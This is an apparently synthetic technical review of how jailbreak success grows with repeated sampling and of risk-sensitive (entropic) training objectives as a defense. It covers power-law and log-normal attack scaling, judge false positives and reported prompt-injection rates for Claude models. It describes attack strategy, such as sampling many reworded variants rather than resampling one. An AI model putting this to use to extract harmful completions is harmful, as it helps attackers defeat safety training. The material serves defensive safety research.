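# Risk-sensitive training objectives for models facing adversarial resampling

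## Repeated sampling and risk-sensitive objectives: the basics

A large language model samples its responses at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and usable instructions for something dangerous the next. Developers mostly train and test these models on average performance, but someone who wants the dangerous instructions needs only one such response and can keep asking. Risk-sensitive objectives, which control theorists have studied since the early 1970s, give extra weight to a system's worst outcomes, so they are a natural candidate for training models that will face such users.

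Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's responses to a prompt is harmful. An attacker who draws a single response (a *completion*) succeeds with probability 0.1%. With more draws from the same model, the probability of at least one harmful completion rises to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, at 100 draws and 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, at 1,000. The attacker reaches a 50% chance of success at 693 draws and 99% at roughly 4,600.

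### The attacker who asks again

The harm rate q(x) of a prompt x is the probability that one completion of x is harmful, and the attack budget n is the number of completions the attacker can draw. If the draws are independent, all n are harmless with probability (1 − q(x))^n, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q(x))^n. Averaging this probability over a set of harmful requests gives the attack success at n. When nq(x) is small, the probability of success is about nq(x), so each extra draw adds about as much risk as the first.

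Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out this threat model in full in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. An attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, the victim model responds, and a judge returns 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. A request counts as broken if any of N attempts scores 1. They let the attacker reword the request at every attempt, so q(x) is the success probability of one whole attempt, rewording included. They note that rewording is optional, since sampling many responses to a fixed prompt can be enough. In practice, attack success rises steeply with N, though how steeply depends on how harm rates vary across requests.

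Harm rates are often small but not zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured these rates, which it calls elicitation probabilities. Many queries had a probability above zero but below 0.01, and some that the model usually refused occasionally produced useful instructions. A safety test that samples each prompt once will record nearly all of these queries as safe.

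Independence is an idealisation that fits an attacker who opens a fresh conversation each time, at a sampling temperature that leaves some randomness in the output, and goes unnoticed by the developer. An attacker who studies each refusal and adapts the next prompt can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one whose account is blocked after twenty refusals will succeed much less often. The independent case is still the right place to begin because it isolates the effect of repetition.

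The judge's errors also carry over into the formula's result, and repeated sampling compounds them. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless completions, attacks on a perfectly safe model will appear to succeed 63% of the time at 1,000 draws. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar effect. Repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal reading by hand. Even at 42%, a refusal on the first try was weak evidence of safety.

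### What ordinary training optimises

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by receiving scores for its own behaviour. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible completion y, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens (the word fragments it writes one at a time). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treated a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters as a policy in this way. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this setup is much simpler than most reinforcement learning because the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole completion counts as one action, and the model receives a single score at the end. The completion usually does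 not affect which prompt comes next.

The score typically comes from a *reward model*, a second network made of a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a completion y. Developers train it on human comparisons of completions. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four, but the usual practice now is to compare two and fit r so that σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, matches the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. A developer can instead prompt an ordinary language model to act as a judge, with written grading instructions. When either method is used to score harm, its output is the *harm cost* C of a completion, which may be graded, say from 0 for harmless to 1 for catastrophic, or simply either 0 or 1.

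Pushing the expected score up without restraint tends to wreck the text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with, and the objective has kept that form:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

Here π_ref is the *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy), the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over completions drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy moves probability onto completions that the reference model rarely produced. The constant λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Ziegler and colleagues gave two general reasons for the penalty, that it preserves some variety in the output and that it keeps the policy within the range of text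 where the reward model's scores are meaningful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used the same objective, a preference score minus a weighted KL term, to train an assistant to be safe as well as useful.

In terms of harm, the standard objective is to minimise E[C] + λ KL. Apart from the KL penalty, it depends on the policy only through the mean of C, which makes it *risk-neutral*.

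### Equal means, unequal tails

Suppose that costs run from 0 to 1 and that two policies respond to the same prompt. Policy A always produces a completion of cost 0.01, perhaps a vague remark of little use to anyone. Policy B produces a completion of cost 0 with probability 0.99 and a full set of instructions, at cost 1, with probability 0.01. Both have a mean cost of 0.01, so a risk-neutral objective scores them equally. An attacker who draws 100 samples gets nothing worse than the vague remark from policy A, but has a 1 − 0.99^100 chance, about 63%, of getting the full instructions from policy B.

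Moving harm out of the reward and into a constraint does not help. Safe RLHF, a variant of the standard recipe, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximises reward subject to E[C] ≤ τ. Policies A and B satisfy that constraint for the same values of τ. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that constraining the mean gives no guarantee about the tail of the cost distribution, and propose constraining the whole distribution. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes a similar complaint about alignment training in general, arguing that maximising expected utility often hides improbable outcomes with very high stakes.

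A low enough mean harm rate still protects against any fixed attack budget, because n draws on a prompt with harm rate q succeed with probability at most nq. But limiting an attacker with 1,000 draws to a 1% chance of success requires a harm rate of about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a training run that samples a few completions per prompt will almost never sample the harmful completions it is supposed to remove. An objective that put more weight on these rare completions would at least increase their effect on training when they appeared.

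### Risk-sensitive control

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, trace the field to Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). A Markov decision process is a system that moves at random between states and yields rewards. The probability of each move depends on the action a decision-maker takes at that step. Howard and Matheson replaced the expected total reward with its *certain equivalent*, the sure amount the decision-maker would accept in place of the gamble. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the example of a choice between 50 for certain and a 5% chance of 1,000. The expected values are equal, but most people take the 50. Howard and Matheson assumed that this aversion to risk does not depend on how much the decision-maker already has. They showed how to compute the best policy by working backwards from the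 end of a finite process, or by repeatedly improving a fixed policy in an endless one.

Constant aversion leads to an exponential function, and the exponential has a great practical merit in problems with many steps. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the total cost breaks up step by step. In the notation of the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* (2024), with cost c(x, u) for taking action u in state x and transition probabilities P, the recursion is

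V_t(x) = min over u of exp(θ c(x, u)) Σ_y P_xy(u) V_{t+1}(y),

which is ordinary dynamic programming with a multiplication where there used to be an addition. Variance has no such convenient recursion. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit the popularity of the exponential criterion mainly to this sort of tractability. It is worth noticing that the merit disappears when a completion is a single action with a single score, since there is then nothing to recurse over. If the exponential is the right choice for a language model, the reason has to lie elsewhere.

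A year later, *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) treated systems whose state changes linearly under the controller's input and random noise. The classical theory minimises an expected quadratic penalty on deviations and effort, and its optimal controller is the same however strong the noise is. Jacobson instead minimised the expected exponential of that penalty. The optimal controller was still linear, but its settings depended on the covariance of the noise. Jacobson also showed that the same controller solves a deterministic game against a second player, an early sign of the link between risk sensitivity and robust control.

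### Exponential utility and entropic risk

The *exponential utility* criterion scores a policy by E[exp(βC)], where C is the cost of a completion and β > 0 is the *risk parameter*. Lower scores are better. Raising a completion's cost by one unit multiplies its weight in the average by e^β. At β = 5, a completion of cost 1 weighs about 148 times as much as a completion of cost 0.

The number E[exp(βC)] has no useful units. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β converts it back to the scale of C, and the result is the *entropic risk*:

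(1/β) log E[exp(βC)].

Entropic risk is the certain equivalent for costs, meaning the fixed cost that is as bad as the random one. A policy whose cost is always c has entropic risk c, and adding a constant to every cost adds the same constant to the risk (the constant risk aversion that Howard and Matheson assumed). For a single prompt, exponential utility and entropic risk rank policies identically because the logarithm is increasing. With a KL penalty added, they can favour different policies because the logarithm changes how harm is weighed against drift from the reference policy.

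For small β the entropic risk has a simple approximation. Expanding the exponential gives

E[exp(βC)] = 1 + β E[C] + (β²/2) E[C²] + …,

and since log(1 + u) = u − u²/2 + …, the logarithm is β E[C] + (β²/2)(E[C²] − E[C]²) + …. Dividing by β leaves

entropic risk ≈ E[C] + (β/2) Var(C).

As β tends to 0, the variance term vanishes and the objective becomes the ordinary expected cost. For larger β, the higher-order terms dominate and the approximation becomes unreliable. The two policies in the earlier example show how quickly the approximation fails. Policy B has variance 0.0099.

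| β | Entropic risk of A (always 0.01) | Entropic risk of B (1 in 100 costs 1) | Mean + (β/2) × variance for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.181 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.540 | 0.060 |

At β = 10, the entropic risk of policy B is 54 times that of policy A, even though their mean costs are equal. As β grows further, the entropic risk of B approaches 1, the cost of its worst completion. *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) applies the same formula to training generative models and describes it as a smooth path from the mean loss to a soft maximum.

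The literature has no agreed sign convention, as Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*. They work with a reward X and maximise −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], with positive β for risk aversion. Substituting X = −C turns this into minus the entropic risk of C, so maximising it is the same as minimising the entropic risk of C. Other writers keep the reward but drop both minus signs, which makes a risk-averse β negative. Here C is always a cost to be minimised, and positive β always means risk aversion. β also commonly denotes the weight on the KL penalty, as in Ziegler and colleagues, Lambert, and Chittepu and colleagues, but here that weight is λ.

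This family of objectives resembles the resampling attacker. An attacker who draws once expects the mean cost, and as the number of draws grows, the most harmful completion obtained approaches the worst that the model can produce. Entropic risk moves between the same two endpoints as β goes from zero to infinity. But β is a weight per unit of cost, whereas the attacker varies the number of draws, and nothing so far guarantees that the two correspond between the endpoints. The comparison is harder still with a yes-or-no judge, because the harm rate alone then fixes the whole distribution of cost on a prompt, and there are no degrees of harm for β to weigh. This leaves open whether minimising an exponential of the cost defends a model against someone who asks n times and keeps the worst answer.

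## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

On a single prompt with harm rate q, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − q)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The curve for a whole benchmark can look quite different because harm rates vary across prompts. For example, suppose two models both have an average harm rate of 1%. The first has a 1% harm rate on every prompt, while the second has a 10% harm rate on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on each prompt will break about 63% of the prompts on the first model but only 10% on the second.

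The attack's failure rate after n attempts is E[(1 − q)^n], where q is a prompt's harm rate, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and the average is over prompts. Within n attempts, the attack almost certainly succeeds on a prompt if q is well above 1/n and almost certainly fails if q is well below 1/n. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of prompts with harm rates below 1/n, or below one in 1,000 for an attack with 1,000 attempts.

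*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter definition of success, counting a prompt as broken only if all k attempts succeed. The probability of this is E[q^k], which measures how many prompts have harm rates near one, at the high end of the distribution. An attacker who needs only one answer doesn't need every attempt to succeed, so the low end is more relevant here.

### A power law from a Beta distribution

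Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that attack success under repeated sampling follows an approximate power law in the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues derived such a law by assuming that the harm rate q varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to q^(a−1) (1 − q)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). The parameter a determines how the density behaves near zero. When a is below 1, the density rises without limit as q approaches zero, so many prompts are very hard to break.

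To get the failure rate, multiply the density by (1 − q)^n and integrate:

E[(1 − q)^n] = (1/B(a, b)) ∫ q^(a−1) (1 − q)^(b+n−1) dq = B(a, b + n)/B(a, b).

Here B is the Beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The integrand has the form of another Beta density, with b + n in place of b, which is why the integral has a closed form. In terms of the Gamma function, the result is

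E[(1 − q)^n] = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + n)/Γ(a + b + n)],

and for large n the second bracket approaches n^(−a). So

failure at n ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] n^(−a).

The rough rule about prompts with q below 1/n leads to the same exponent. Near zero, the density is roughly proportional to q^(a−1), so its integral from 0 to 1/n is roughly proportional to n^(−a).

Ten times as many attempts divide the failure rate by 10^a. Feng and colleagues fitted values of a from 0.15 to 1.44, so the same tenfold increase divides the failure rate by 1.4 in one case and by 28 in another. (They write at one point that a small a means fast amplification of risk, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

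The power law applies to an attacker who wants an answer to a particular request. An attacker who would accept any harmful completion, and who draws a new request at random for every attempt, succeeds each time with probability a/(a + b), the average harm rate. Feng and colleagues show that the probability that all n attempts fail then falls exponentially, as (b/(a + b))^n, because a hard request affects only one attempt.

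### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested the law on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They used all twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each request in each combination, they ran 10,000 attempts, enough to measure success at 1,000 attempts directly. They then tried to predict that measurement from 100 of the attempts, drawn at random.

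The obvious method estimates each request's harm rate as its number of successes in 100 attempts divided by 100 and puts that estimate into the formula for n attempts, but this goes wrong for the requests that matter most. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a harm rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. A request with one success gets a rate of 1% and a 99.996% predicted chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The predicted share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts is therefore barely higher than the share already broken after 100.

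The paper's own method, SABER, fits a and b to the counts by maximum likelihood, treating each count as a binomial draw from an unknown q. Zero successes in 100 attempts then count as evidence that q is low, without forcing it to zero. The preferred version predicts the failure rate at 1,000 attempts by multiplying the observed rate at 100 by (100/1,000)^a. Its mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the obvious method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve individual errors. The largest of those errors was 6.05 points. SABER can also predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For one combination, it used data from 200 attempts to predict that 95% success would take 466 attempts, and the actual number was 484.

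A Beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, too many requests had harm rates close to 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues also allow for requests that never succeed by giving a fraction of requests a harm rate of exactly zero, so attack success levels off below 100%. With 100 attempts per request, it is very hard to tell such a request from one with a harm rate of one in 10,000, and the difference matters only to an attacker with thousands of attempts.

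Because a and b vary between attacks, an attack that does better than another with one attempt can do worse with fifteen. Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the calculation below reproduces it from their fitted parameters.

| Attack on GPT-4.1-mini | Calculated success at 1 | At 15 | At 1,000 | Measured at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher first-try rate (a = 0.16, b = 0.44) | 27% | 52% | 76% | 75% |
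| Lower first-try rate (a = 0.37, b = 2.14) | 15% | 56% | 90% | 93% |

The attack with the higher first-try rate succeeds on some requests almost every time and on others almost never, so further attempts add little. The other attack has a modest chance on most requests, so its success rate rises more with repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a larger swing on another model, Vicuna-7B. One attack led another by 32 points under the original settings and trailed it by 50 when each was limited to five candidate responses. That limit also changed how one of the attacks searched, so the number of attempts may not account for all of the swing.

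If a developer compares two training methods by their harm rates on a single try, the one that looks safer may fail sooner under repeated sampling.

### A drifting exponent

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. Biroli writes the harm rate of a request as q = exp(−E), where the barrier E is normally distributed across requests with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Harm rates therefore follow a log-normal distribution, which has far fewer values extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution.

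The consequence for the growth curve follows from the rough rule. A request survives n attempts if q is below 1/n, meaning that its barrier is above log n. For large n, the probability of this behaves mainly like exp(−(log n − μ)²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to log n gives a local exponent of about

(log n − μ)/σ².

This number would settle at a constant under a power law, but it keeps rising with log n under a log-normal distribution. In the log-normal case, extrapolating with a fixed exponent will overestimate the model's safety at large numbers of attempts.

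Biroli tested random perturbations of the prompt on five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Biroli fitted the law to at most 100 perturbed variants of each of 400 prompts and then ran 10,000 variants. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the log-normal law differed from the measured failure rate by an average factor of about 1.2 on both models. The Beta law differed by a factor of about 1.6 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. On the larger model, the local exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Under a stricter judge it rose from 0.13 to 0.65. It did not plateau under either judge.

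These results conflict less with those of Feng and colleagues than Biroli's language suggests. Biroli extrapolated by a factor of 100, while Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of ten, over which the exponent drifts only modestly. The two studies also measured error differently. Feng and colleagues used percentage points of success, while Biroli used a logarithmic scale of failure, on which predicting 4% failure when the true rate is 2% is a large error. Feng and colleagues also note that their method tends to underestimate success, as it did in nine of their twelve combinations. This hints at the same drift, since the method would underestimate success if the exponent kept rising after the fit.

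The log-normal law looks like the safer choice for large numbers of attempts, at least for small open models under random perturbation. It also stayed accurate on prompts that Biroli left out of the fit. Neither paper tests the strongest deployed models, and Biroli excludes attacks that adapt to the model's refusals.

Models with the same average harm rate can differ widely in attack success after many attempts. Biroli's fitted values are μ = 3.07 and σ = 0.55 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and μ = 4.40 and σ = 1.76 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both pairs imply an average harm rate of about 5%, but at 100 attempts they imply an attack success of 97% on the smaller model and 63% on the larger. This is because the larger model has many more prompts with very low harm rates, offset in the average by some with much higher rates.

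Biroli therefore makes the odd recommendation that, for a given typical barrier, a defender facing a large attack budget should prefer barriers that vary widely, because a few will be high enough to hold until the budget runs out. Other prompts will then succeed almost immediately. Whether this is acceptable depends on which prompts those are, which can't be seen from the success rate because it counts every request equally. A model that protected minor requests perfectly but gave way on the most dangerous ones would have widely varying barriers and a good score.

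Ordinary training already seems to produce some of this spread. Before instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a fitted median harm rate of about 49%, with σ = 0.32. After tuning, the median had fallen to about 1.2% and σ had grown to 1.76. Tuning made nearly all prompts safer, but some far more than others.

### Variants of a prompt and completions of a variant

Feng and colleagues count a rewording and the completion it draws as one attempt. Biroli gives them separate budgets, N variants of the prompt and M completions of each variant. If p is the harm rate of one variant, the attack on a request fails with probability

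(E[(1 − p)^M])^N,

where the expectation runs over variants. Completions of one variant are independent once the variant is fixed, but they share its value of p. If the first 50 completions of a variant are harmless, the variant is probably a resistant one, and the next 50 are likely to be harmless too.

When harm rates vary across variants of a request, an attacker is more likely to succeed by sampling many variants once than by sampling one variant many times. Suppose that half the variants have a harm rate of 2% and the other half have a harm rate of zero. One completion for each of 100 random variants succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. One hundred completions of a single random variant succeed with probability 43%, since half the time the attacker has picked a variant that never works. The general result follows because (1 − p)^M, the probability that M completions of a variant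 with harm rate p all fail, is a convex function of p. Its average is therefore at least (1 − E[p])^M, the probability that one completion for each of M random variants fails every time.

For small M the difference is slight, and in Biroli's model success depends almost entirely on the product NM. Increasing M further helps less once M reaches about one over the harm rate of the request's most vulnerable variants. For a typical request on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, that harm rate was about 12%, so the threshold is eight or nine completions.

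Biroli found direct evidence that vulnerability is a property of the prompt variant. A linear probe, a simple regression on the model's internal activations, estimated each variant's vulnerability before the model began its completion. It explained 69% of the variation on prompts not used to train it. A safety test that samples one wording 1,000 times can therefore make a model look much safer than a test that samples 1,000 wordings once each.

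Differences between requests also make the outcomes of repeated attempts correlated. Under the Beta model, the outcomes of two attempts on the same randomly chosen request have correlation 1/(a + b + 1). With the parameters fitted to the two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the correlation is 0.63 for the attack with the higher first-try success rate and 0.28 for the other. A repeat adds less to the average success rate when attempts are more strongly correlated.

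Sampling temperature, which controls how random the completions are, also shifts the curve. In Biroli's model, only part of the barrier depends on temperature. For a variant with a harm rate of 5% at temperature 1 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, halving the temperature would reduce the rate to about 1.5% for a typical request. Under a simpler rule, in which the whole barrier scales with temperature, the rate would drop to 0.25%. Biroli tested the model's predictions at four temperatures outside the fit, and their error was 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than the simpler rule's. Low-temperature sampling would therefore give some protection, but less than the simpler rule predicts.

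### From polynomial to exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the scaling law changes form when an attack is strong. They tested Llama and OLMo models with and without adversarial text added to the prompt. Without it, the attack's failure rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, n. With it, the failure rate fell exponentially at large n on the weaker models, but stayed close to a power law on a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5.

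Their explanation rests on the lowest harm rate in the population. Let q_min be the lower limit of the harm rates, and suppose that the share of prompts close to that limit shrinks like a power ν of the distance from it. Their theorem, restated in terms of harm rates, is that for large n

failure at n ≈ constant × (1 − q_min)^n × n^(−ν).

If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, q_min is zero, the exponential factor disappears and a power law remains. The Beta distribution is a case of this, with ν = a. If even the safest prompts keep some probability of a harmful completion, q_min is positive and the exponential factor eventually takes over. On this account a strong attack raises the floor under all the harm rates at once. (A log-normal distribution falls outside the theorem, because its share of prompts near zero shrinks faster than any power.)

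Biroli offers a more mundane explanation based on the benchmark's finite size. With finitely many prompts, one has the lowest harm rate, q_min, which is usually above zero. The measured attack failure rate after n attempts is an average of P exponentials, one for each of the P prompts. Once n exceeds about 1/q_min, the hardest prompt accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the curve becomes approximately (1 − q_min)^n/P. If every prompt in a benchmark is breakable, its curve must eventually decay exponentially, whatever law holds in the wider population.

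On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the break came at about 111 attempts, after which the local exponent rose from around 2 to around 100. Biroli also recomputed the curve for random subsets of the prompts. Each subset's curve followed the same law until the subset's hardest prompt dominated it, which happened after more attempts in larger subsets.

That is good evidence about Biroli's data, but it does not settle what happened in the experiments of Halder and colleagues, who used other models and stronger attacks. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the benchmark's size causes the exponential phase, adding prompts should keep delaying it. If the attack has given every prompt a minimum harm rate above zero, the phase should begin after about the same number of attempts however many prompts the benchmark contains. The distinction matters to defenders because a real minimum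 means that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed on any request, whereas an effect of benchmark size would not show whether requests outside the benchmark are vulnerable.

### When the judge supplies the floor

A judge's false positives also compound with repeated sampling. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction ε of harmless completions, no measured harm rate can fall below ε, and the exponential phase begins once n is well past 1/ε.

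In Biroli's data, the sudden break into an exponential phase at 111 attempts was largely due to the judge's mistakes. The main judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of the smaller Qwen model's completions as unsafe, while the stricter HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same completions. Biroli labelled 500 completions by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. After weighting the sample to match the full run, only 14% of Granite's flags marked real harm, compared with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. On the 20 hardest prompts, the audit covered 97 completions that only Granite had flagged, and 2 of them were harmful. Granite's error rate on those prompts was about 1.4%, enough to make attacks on most of them appear to succeed within about 100 attempts. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, the fitted law puts the break at about 20,000 attempts.

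Under the stricter judge's labels, the median harm rate fell from 4.6% to about 0.15%, but the log-normal law still extrapolated well. A growth curve can therefore accurately describe what a judge will flag and still be a poor estimate of how often an attacker gets harmful output they can use.

The audit suggests that the judges may also have missed many harmful completions. Biroli checked 96 completions that both judges had passed and found 3 harmful, counting partial and degraded answers. The judges passed 3.8 million completions in that run, so at that rate they would have missed about 119,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as they caught between them. The sample is tiny, and its 95% interval runs from 1% to 9%, but even at the low end the misses would outnumber the catches. A method that trains a model on a judge's scores inherits both kinds of error, and the false positives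 will be most concentrated among the rare completions that the judge scores as very harmful on otherwise safe prompts.

### Many-attempt figures for deployed models

Few developers publish attack success rates for more than one number of attempts. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results by number of attempts, while OpenAI published a single score for its GPT-5.5 model, and Google and Meta published no multi-attempt results. These figures concern *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows them. Prompt injection differs from resampling a harmful request, but the same arithmetic applies if q is the chance that one attempt succeeds in a given scenario.

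The figures below come from Anthropic's tests and from benchmarks by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported by VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The settings differ, so the rows do not form a single trend.

| Claude model and setting | Success at 1 attempt | Success at more attempts |
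|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10; 63% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | no figure | 57.1% at 200 |
| Opus 4.6, constrained coding environment | 0% | 0% at 200 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan general test | no figure | 5.5% at 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan general test | no figure | 2.0% at 15 |

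The three data points for Opus 4.5 are enough to reject a uniform harm rate. If every attempt had succeeded independently with probability 4.7%, success would have been 38% at 10 attempts, close to the reported 33.6%, but 99% at 100, far above the reported 63%. A Beta distribution matched to the figures for 1 and 10 attempts fits somewhat better, but still gives about 85% at 100. Either a good share of the scenarios were nearly unbreakable, or the attempts within a scenario were too similar to count as independent draws. Three averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but the number of successes in each scenario would largely settle which is right.

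More recent attack success rates are much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the largest agentic-safety gains were in resistance to prompt injection, and The Decoder gives a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what an attacker might try, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

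A model can also get better at resisting injection while getting worse at refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark, but reports that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

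## Exponential cost when harm comes in degrees

A resampling attacker draws n completions and keeps the one with the highest cost. Entropic risk is most likely to match this attacker on a single prompt with graded costs, where β controls how much more heavily severe harms count than mild ones.

### The tilted gradient

Training lowers an objective by following its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the gradient of the expected cost is

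E[C ∇ log π(y | x)],

where the average runs over completions y drawn from the model. Stepping against it lowers the log-probability of each sampled completion in proportion to its cost. For entropic risk, differentiating the logarithm gives

∇ (1/β) log E[exp(βC)] = (1/β) ∇E[exp(βC)] / E[exp(βC)].

The parameters affect a completion's probability but not its cost, and ∇π = π ∇ log π, so the numerator ∇E[exp(βC)] equals E[exp(βC) ∇ log π(y | x)]. The *tilted distribution* reweights the model's own distribution towards harm:

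π_β(y | x) = π(y | x) exp(βC) / E[exp(βC)].

In terms of this distribution, the gradient of entropic risk is

(1/β) E[∇ log π(y | x)], with y drawn from π_β.

This is the ordinary policy gradient, with completions drawn from the tilted distribution and each assigned the same cost, 1/β. The degree of harm no longer appears as a multiplier because it already determines how often each completion is drawn. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) prove a version for multi-step processes. The tilt in their version also applies to the transitions between states, which don't arise when a model answers a prompt only once.

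In practice the model samples from its own distribution, and the training code supplies the weights. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, derive the weights for language models. With rewards converted to costs, each sampled completion receives the penalty

(1/β) (exp(βC)/E[exp(βC)] − 1).

Subtracting 1 does not change the average gradient. As β tends to 0, the penalty becomes C − E[C], and the subtraction reduces to the usual baseline. Jiang and colleagues use the formula for the opposite purpose, to give more weight to rare correct solutions to mathematics problems.

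Suppose a model's completions are harmless 90% of the time, partly useful to an attacker (cost 0.5) 9% of the time, and fully harmful (cost 1) 1% of the time.

| Cost | Probability | Tilted, β = 5 | Tilted, β = 10 | Penalty, risk-neutral | Penalty, β = 5 | Penalty, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 25.9% | 0.4% | −0.055 | −0.143 | −0.100 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 31.5% | 5.7% | 0.445 | 0.500 | −0.037 |
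| 1 | 1% | 42.6% | 93.9% | 0.945 | 8.328 | 9.292 |

At β = 10, the penalty on the partly useful completion is negative, so the update favours it. A completion's penalty is positive only if its cost exceeds the entropic risk, which is 0.546 here, whereas the risk-neutral threshold is the mean cost of 0.055. The partly useful completion's penalty becomes positive again once the fully harmful completion's probability falls below about 0.6%. Until then, strong risk aversion shifts probability from the fully harmful completion to the partly useful one, which is a poor trade if the attacker can work with a partly useful answer.

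### A bound on the worst of n draws

Let M be the highest cost among n completions with costs C₁, …, Cₙ. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

exp(β E[M]) ≤ E[exp(βM)].

The exponential is also increasing, so exp(βM) is the largest of the n numbers exp(βCᵢ). Because these numbers are all positive, their sum is at least as large as the largest of them:

E[exp(βM)] ≤ E[exp(βC₁) + … + exp(βCₙ)] = n E[exp(βC)].

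Combining the two inequalities, taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

E[M] ≤ (1/β)(log n + log E[exp(βC)]).

The right-hand side is (log n)/β plus the entropic risk. The inequality holds for every β above 0, and the draws need not be independent as long as each has the model's distribution. For fixed β and n, reducing the entropic risk by 0.1 lowers the upper bound on the attacker's expected best result by 0.1. This is the main formal argument for training on entropic risk to defend against resampling.

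By a similar argument, an attacker who needs a completion with cost at least c gets one in n draws with probability at most n exp(−βc) E[exp(βC)]. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) makes the same connection for training losses. The quantity log E[exp(βC)] is the cumulant generating function used in large deviations theory, and minimising its sample version approximately minimises the probability of a large loss.

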